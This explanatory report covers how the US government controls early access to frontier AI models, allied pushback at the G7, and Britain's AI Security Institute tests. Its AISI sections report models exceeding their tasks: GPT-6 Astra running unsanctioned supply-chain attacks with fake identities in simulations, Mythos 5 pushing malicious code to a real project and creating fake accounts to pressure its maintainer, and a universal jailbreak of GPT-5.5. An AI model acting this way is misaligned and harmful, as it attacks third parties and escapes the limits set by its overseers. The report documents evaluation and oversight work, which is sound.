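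Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the closest public link between standards and access. He told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that the standards could be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". If the United States and its allies accepted the same tests, a model that passed them might be available in all of those countries. Lehane did not explain what would happen to a country that rejected the standards or to a model that failed the tests.

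Mensch was wary of this bargain. He told POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards is one way for a company to become "unassailable" outside the United States. Mensch has a commercial reason to say this, since Mistral competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but his concern is fair. If the US government both writes the tests and controls the exports, an ally that wants access has little choice but to follow American rules. Brookings, an American think tank, recommended that the G7 accept the companies' offer of standards, but make the standards enforceable and also use them to address the companies' effects on the public.

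The participants also described the forum's membership differently. According to OpenAI's briefing, Altman's standards were meant to be accepted globally, while Lehane spoke of a forum for democratic countries, which Macron also wanted. Such a forum can coordinate the countries where most Western frontier developers work, but Chinese developers would not have to follow its tests.

### The part played by China

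China came up several times at lunch, according to notes that one participant shared with POLITICO. The speakers worried that American companies could lose their early lead, partly because China has the energy supplies that the most powerful models need. Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive of the British company Synthesia, said afterwards that the G7 countries and their allies had to band together to win the AI race. Macron wanted better regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China".

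The allies' diplomats cited China in arguing for the exemption, as Lutnick had in arguing for the ban. The diplomats told The National that if the Americans did not want China to catch up with US and European technology, the answer was to set up trusted partners and exchange innovations. Both sides worried about China, but they disagreed on whether giving allies access would strengthen the group or give spies another way to get the technology.

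The diplomats' argument is persuasive for defensive work, because a French agency that repairs its systems with a frontier model becomes harder for China to attack. But the argument does not address the risk that someone steals an account in an allied country, or that an approved company has a customer in China. Fear of China helped the leaders and executives sound united at lunch, but it gave them no way to decide which users should get access.

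### What became of the scheme?

Bitter reported that, after the summit, Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. Access widened when Lutnick lifted the controls for everyone on 30 June, which made the exemption for allies unnecessary.

The allies' request may have added to the pressure on Lutnick, but the reasons he is known to have given concerned Anthropic's commitments, and no public evidence ties his decision to Evian. If he or a successor required licences again, the allies would have no exemption, as in June.

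Macron's platform stayed under discussion for longer. POLITICO reported that the G7 planned a ministerial meeting in September to shape it. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken that day with G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had backed the idea a week earlier, again with the Financial Stability Board as the model. Solomon's board would evaluate models before release. That could give Canada a say in testing, but it would not entitle a Canadian company to use a model afterwards.

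G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on Evian, and all seven countries and the EU took part. France issued a statement as chair, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, summarised from the Japanese government's provisional translation. It covers two kinds of danger from frontier models:

- The models themselves may create cybersecurity problems or behave in unintended ways that lead to a loss of control.
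- Malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The ministers discussed what developers could do about these dangers before and after release. They saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them. The members would draw on existing bodies, and developers would take part voluntarily.

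The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group, but it remained one of several options. The G7 already has four channels that touch on the subject, for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries, and the new group would connect them if a serious problem arose suddenly. Such a group could give allies a quick way, which they lacked in June, to reach senior American officials before or after another shutdown. But the account by 春夏冬 mentions no plan for access to models, and a chair's statement is weaker than a text that all the ministers have agreed.

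Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which France published on 9 November, lists the Evian meeting on AI among the efforts that led to it. The signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", and their first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Canada published the same text as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Next Web reported that the United States did not sign, so the call does not bind the one government that had cut off the others. G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026).

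As of early December 2026, there is no public G7 agreement on trusted partners, no list of them and no procedure for applying. Foreign institutions have instead obtained access one at a time from the companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access from Anthropic in September, and NATO got it from OpenAI in November. These institutions are trusted partners in practice, but nothing the G7 has published would protect their access if the Commerce Department sent another letter.

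## How does the US government choose who sees new models first?

Since June 2026 the US government has chosen early users of new American models by negotiating with each developer. It has not published the names of the chosen organisations, the criteria or a way to apply. Companies take part voluntarily under an executive order of 2 June, and officials worked out the details in a framework they have kept private. There is no public rule on whether a foreign government could qualify.

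### Executive Order 14409

Axios reported that officials argued for weeks over how restrictive the order should be and whether to make it mandatory. The administration had reportedly dropped a similar order in May because President Trump worried that cumbersome rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he called this "a game changer" because companies could go through the review without delaying their releases.

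The text published by the White House sets up a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
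3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order does not limit how long partners may have exclusive access. If a company used all 30 days and then restricted its model to partners for as long as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public would wait about six weeks, as would foreign organisations that were not partners.

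The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. In another section of the order, Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. The order does not mention allies or foreign governments, so officials could include them but don't have to consider them.

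The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that Trump had given the main decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. The firm added that a developer outside the United States, such as a French company, would have to hand its model to an American spy agency to have it assessed, which its own government might not like.

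The last part of the section on frontier models bars using that section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives companies limited protection, because the clause covers only that section and the rest of the order leaves government departments' existing legal powers untouched. Lutnick could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave off a list cannot use it to challenge the decision.

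### The release of GPT-5.6

The government first helped choose a model's early users in June, more than a month before the framework was due. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios.

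The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office made the request. The US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June and wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

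OpenAI's own assessment was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the browsers Firefox and Chromium, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety rules. One reason the company gave for a phased release was that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That is a fair argument for starting small, but it does not explain why the government needed to approve the customers.

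OpenAI said that it shared names with the government and received feedback during the selection, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In its public announcement, the company said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman's memo to staff suggests that officials could refuse a customer. Either way, OpenAI supplied the names, so an organisation with no relationship to the company was unlikely to be considered.

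All the partners were based in the United States, although their overseas employees could also use the model, according to the AFP report *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (eNCA, 2026). Lutnick's list for Mythos 5, approved the same day, worked the same way. In both cases officials sorted users by employer, which is much easier for a developer to check than nationality. But this does little to keep a model away from foreigners, and it excludes allied institutions that may have better security than some of the approved companies.

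OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement, saying it should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners". It complied with the request because it considered this the best way to get a wider release within weeks.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI opened the model to the public two days later, thirteen days after the limited launch.

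Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. The delay was short, but a foreign customer could not know what officials had asked for or whether they would ask for more next time.

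### Gold Eagle

In the June order Trump also called for a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws, check what they found and decide which patches to distribute first. The administration launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. On 17 July CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which organisations could use new models before their public release.

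Accounts of that report differ on whether government approval is already required. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* said that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* said that future releases "could require" such approval. The White House repeated that companies made these decisions themselves.

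The order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing users. A different section leaves that choice to developers and the government jointly, so CNBC's source was describing an expansion of the clearinghouse's job. The expansion makes some practical sense, because the people who coordinate the search for flaws should have a good idea of which organisations most need help. But a foreign electricity company that wanted early access would then have to persuade an American security programme as well as the developer.

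Later events do not clearly confirm the report. Applications for access still went to the companies, which may have consulted officials privately, but no public account mentions Gold Eagle approving the access that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO obtained in the autumn.

The report also came out at an awkward time for supporters of tighter control, just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. That model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to Quartz (2026). Sacks called the result "concerning" and warned, "This is how you lose the AI race." If a Chinese model of similar ability is available to anyone, keeping the American one from an ally gives the United States little security. But one benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 was as good at finding software flaws, the ability that most worried officials.

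### The August framework

The framework was due by 1 August, 60 days after the order. White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meetings. However, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework itself was discussed. Reports also differ on whether the text was final. Nolan wrote that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement, while Forlini called the framework a draft.

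People who attended or heard about the meetings gave Axios and Nolan most of what the public knows about its contents:

| Subject | What sources reported | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state of the art" or a national security risk |
| Open-weight models | Excluded, with no restrictions on them after release | Whether a developer could still submit one |
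| Timing | Up to 30 days of review, on a model as close to launch as possible | Whether officials can ask for more time |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who has the final say |
| Early users | "Trusted partners" | Their names, the criteria and whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported definition seems wider than the one in Trump's June order, which based the "covered frontier model" category on cyber capability alone. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons or other dangers. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials meant to widen the category or the sources were paraphrasing.

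During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would address the problem of what companies do with powerful models before releasing them, which many earlier proposals had missed. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models, including one that was unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restriction would also hurt a developer that relies on its newest model for its own research.

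Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether their exclusion helps them. It frees them from the review, which may help them catch up with the leaders, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also means the review doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway. Foreign governments can download any open-weight model without an American official's consent, while the closed models they asked about at the G7 summit in Evian remain subject to the private process.

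Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, criticised the use of "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, said a rulebook that only the companies could read would not work. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models and co-sponsors a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require this.

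The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a published test could show attackers what a model can do and help developers train for it. That reasoning hardly applies to the rules for choosing partners, since the administration could publish who is eligible and how to apply without revealing anything about the tests. Publishing the partners' names is harder to justify, because attackers might then target organisations with early access.

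Many American companies were also unsure how to join the programme, according to The Information's September article *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, which called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A foreign ministry would have found it even harder to learn how to join, since American companies could at least ask officials they already knew.

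By early October, sources had told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the Commerce Department managed the reviews of models and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This does not establish who chooses a model's early users. The same department cut off foreign users in June, so a developer negotiating a review is dealing with officials who can also require an export licence.

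Senior officials disagree about how far the process should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including the reviews. Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. A new White House task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a policy, so the arrangements could change in early 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its vice-chairs, told Curi that federal agencies might each end up regulating part of the industry. That would give foreign governments more offices to deal with.

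### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

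Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments concern how a company supervises its own models and do not cover which customers or countries may use them.

The companies had set no dates in September, but on 3 December they met the task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of the five commitments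 concerns foreign access.

An auditor's findings could still be useful abroad. A government deciding whether to let its hospitals use a model would want to know whether an outsider had checked the developer's controls. But the companies did not set a date for the auditors to finish, and the deadlines include no promise to publish the results or share them with other governments.

Kupor and other officials argue that audits and reports to company boards can be as effective as government oversight, because a company that misleads its investors about its safety controls could face lawsuits or penalties under securities law. This is a real incentive, especially for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both filed to sell shares to the public. But it protects investors, and a foreign agency that loses access to a model usually isn't an investor. The White House was also considering whether to make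 the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Is this a licensing system?

In August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, said Trump had taken control of the release of frontier models without authority from Congress. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The paper says that no single step amounts to a licence, but that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat that made later "requests" very hard to refuse.

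The think tank regularly criticizes Trump, and part of its case rests on what he might do. It imagines his administration giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the scenario shows how much depends on officials' good faith when the list of partners is secret.

Critics with different politics reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country has had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, with no consistent rules. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It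 wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

The White House answers that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies take part by choice. OpenAI also said it had agreed to its limited release. Kupor adds that detailed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately because the technology changes so quickly.

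The companies' experiences support each side in part.

| Company and model | What the government did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required an export licence for foreign users | Anthropic disabled both models; the government lifted the controls after 18 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release and vetted the customers | OpenAI agreed, made changes and opened the model to the public after 13 days |
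| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before its release | Google released it, with no reported restrictions |

Anthropic's case was compulsory by any definition, but Lutnick acted under export law, not the voluntary process. Google's case fits the White House's description. The disagreement is mostly about OpenAI, which had no legal duty to comply. It had planned an open launch but accepted the restriction two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". For OpenAI in June, the request worked much like a licence requirement, except that licence applicants usually know the criteria and can often appeal.

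The government can also pressure developers in other ways. Four days after the June order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that lets agencies end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Although it doesn't address release dates, a company with large government contracts may still consider it when an official asks for a delay.

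The charge is harder to sustain for the industry as a whole. Developers of open-weight models and of less advanced closed models can release them without any review. Curi's account of the reviews up to October mentions no model that the government blocked. There is no example yet of a company refusing a request under the June order and releasing its model anyway. Anthropic came closest on 12 June, and the export-control letter followed. Review is legally voluntary, but whether a developer could refuse in practice will remain unclear until another one does.

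Being able to see the rules matters more to foreign governments than whether the system counts as licensing. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, they could look up their status on a list. There is no such list for early access to new models, and neither the developer nor US officials have to explain a refusal.

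## Should allied governments test American models before release?

Britain wants early access to American models partly so that it can test them. The results from its testing body, AISI, are a good argument for allied testing, but AISI receives new models only because developers agree to share them. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test first. It dropped the request in October, but Britain still has no guarantee that it will receive the next model.

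### What AISI tests, and on whose terms

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff measure how well a model can break into computer networks and help with laboratory experiments. They also look for skills a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself, and try to get past its safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they found weaknesses in every system they tested. But of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

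Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. AISI depends on developers to share a model early enough for its findings to affect the launch. It also often needs a version with the safeguards switched off, to see what the model can do if someone gets past them. Ordinary customers never get that version, so AISI needs a developer's help even after a model is on sale.

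On 12 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards. Developers may share more with AISI because it cannot punish them, but they can also stop sharing without breaking any rule.

### What the tests found in 2026

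In April AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed a challenge at that level before April 2025.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first exploration to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

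The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the range had no staff defending it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. A newer version later solved the second range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's results were more useful than Anthropic's own figures to a government deciding how worried to be about Mythos, because AISI was not selling the model.

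AISI's second important finding is that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked to. In such an attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI tested the model before OpenAI released it on 3 September, and asked it only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The model ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

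The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, carried out unsanctioned attacks less often than Astra. The institute (AISI) had turned off the classifiers that normally block this behaviour, so the results show what the model attempts without them, and public users should see much less of it. AISI published the results 25 days after Astra's launch. OpenAI may have learned of them sooner, but customers and other governments did not have them when they decided whether to use the model.

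AISI published its results on its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December. This simulated network has stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the new ranges, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI ran these tests with safeguards off, which it could not have done on an ordinary customer's account. It is not clear whether it ran any of them before release.

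### The dispute of September and October

According to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model, to a limited group. Anthropic said that only "a set of US organisations" could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners quickly.

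AISI was not in the first group. Jones (2026), relaying the Financial Times, wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before released a model without submitting it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has since acknowledged that it lacked access. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, the news led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. But OpenAI had given AISI GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so not all American developers had denied it access.

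Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models too and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from AISI that month. Other accounts name only Mythos 5.1.

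On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

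The main events are fairly well established. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Politico had two unnamed sources for the request, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The Telegraph was at first the only source for the reversal, but Narayan confirmed it publicly.

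Several details still depend on one newspaper's sources:

- Politico is the only source for the claim that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and for the official's explanation of it.
- The Telegraph is the source for the claims that Narayan's private lobbying brought about the reversal and that the restored access includes Google DeepMind's models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarises its account.

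Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI is also uncertain. Butcher wrote that a White House order prompted the decision. That is plausible, and Politico also wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. But Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and nobody has published the date of the request. By 9 September Anthropic had given no reason for leaving AISI out, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

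Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so for that model the gap was at least 40 days. It may have lasted longer, because the minister's announcement concerned access in general. AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, and the institute said it expected to test other developers' models.

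### The American case for going first

The senior official told Politico that the United States should review the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

This position is reasonable in one respect. The US government has to answer to Americans if an American model helps someone attack their hospitals, and Britain accepted at Bletchley in 2023 that the country where a model is developed has the leading role in testing it. The policy is also compatible with AISI's earlier work, because although AISI helped test Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before launch, American agencies may have seen both models first.

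It is harder to see how a British test endangers American systems, since AISI measures a model without selling it or giving it to the public. The official seems to have treated a government tester like any other foreign partner that might use the model. Britain could use early access to protect its own networks, but that would not leave the United States worse off.

A better argument for Washington, which the official is not reported to have made, is that testing can itself go wrong. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people outside the exercise. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

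The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the models internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It could resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, AISI could not have run its riskiest tests on the model anyway, though it could have used full simulation, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

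The incident is a reason to require good security from every tester, and perhaps to limit the number of testers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had similar accidents in their own tests, so it is a weak reason to exclude foreign testers in particular.

### The British case for a second tester

Supporters of AISI's access argue that more testers find more faults, and AISI's record supports them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Although OpenAI had strong reason to find such weaknesses first, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

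This shows that an outside tester finds faults that a developer misses, but not whether a British tester would find faults that an American one misses. Judging that would require comparing AISI's findings on a model with those of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, and much of the American work is secret. A second team with different tools and staff will probably catch some extra problems, but nobody outside the two governments can say how many.

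AISI's testing is also valuable because American officials review models under a framework they have not released. AISI publishes many of its results, with the number of attempts and the limits of each test, so a hospital in Manchester or a ministry in Tokyo can read them. If AISI lost access, other countries would lose much of their information about these models that does not come from the developers.

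The other British argument is that allies share the risk. Once a model is on sale, or someone steals it, criminals can use it against British targets as easily as American ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A government that expects such attacks needs to know what the model can do before they begin. The United States could help by sharing its own test results, but Britain would have to trust them without checking, and American agencies might not have tested what most worries the British.

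### Would a fixed order of testing satisfy both?

The two governments could agree that American agencies always test a model first and allied testers follow soon after. Washington would keep its priority, and AISI would know when to expect access. Whether this works depends on how much time is left before the launch.

The American review can take up to 30 days and may last until the launch. If it does, Britain's AISI, which goes second, has no time to test the model before release. A developer could delay the launch to give AISI time, but it would lose sales and might fall behind a competitor.

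The two periods could overlap instead. If AISI began on day 15 of a 30-day review, the United States would have a two-week head start and AISI would have two weeks before the launch, with no extra delay. The two countries could also test at the same time, as the American and British institutes did in late 2024 when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

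Testing second lets the British work on something closer to the version that people will use, because a developer may change a model before they start. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-5.6 during its talks with US officials in June. But if the British find a serious fault on day 28, the developer has little time to fix it. The institutes could reduce this problem by telling each other about serious faults at once.

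An overlap would satisfy Washington if it wants to test first, since tests can end on an agreed date, but not if it wants to finish securing American systems first. Companies using Mythos found flaws much faster than anyone could patch them, so securing those systems could take months, and the allies might not get their turn before a launch. Politico reported that the request concerned US testing, but the official's explanation was about securing systems. Britain would need to settle which it was agreeing to.

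The agreement would also have to cover what happens when the American review runs late, and which allies take part. If France, Japan and Canada each wanted two weeks for testing, developers would face a long queue or several tests at once, with more chances of an accident. One or two allied bodies could test for the rest and share their results. AISI is the obvious candidate, but France might not want to depend on Britain as Britain depends on the United States.

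Even a short published agreement would be an improvement. The reports of the October reversal describe restored access but no set order or minimum period for the British tests, and another phone call from the White House to the developers could end that access.

### The European route

The EU has chosen to rely on law. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. The Commission can do this for two reasons:

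- to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has supplied are not enough
- to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists

The Commission's AI Office runs the evaluation and may appoint outside experts. It can request access through the model's programming interface (API) or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

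These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the Act's duties on developers did. It is unclear whether the Commission has used them to demand access to a model. Five weeks after they took effect, the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5, but it wanted the model for defence and apparently got it by negotiation.

| | Britain's AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The developer's consent | Article 92 of the AI Act |
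| Usual timing | Often before release | Mainly once a model is on the EU market |
| Models it can reach | Any that a developer shares, including restricted ones | General-purpose models covered by the Act |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | A fine |
| What it can do about a serious fault | Tell the developer and the public | Require changes, restrictions or withdrawal |

The Commission's legal position is stronger than AISI's but may be of little use before a launch. The Act requires developers that put models on the EU market to do their own safety tests, but not to submit each model for official testing first. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the company could argue that the model was not on the EU market and the Commission had no right to see it. The Commission's legal position is therefore weakest with the restricted models that most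 concern governments.

The Act doesn't bind the US government either. If the Commerce Department required an export licence for a model, as it did in June, Anthropic might have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. It would probably obey Washington and, if necessary, stop selling the model in Europe.

Britain could pass a similar law and make testing a condition of sale, possibly with a deadline before launch. Its market is smaller than the EU's, so a developer could more easily launch elsewhere first. The government's planned changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Butcher describes them, would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches but would not give AISI a right to access models. For now, Britain seems to get more from voluntary access than it could quickly get from a law, but a law would give it something to fall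 back on if Washington objected again.

### Do the institutes share models?

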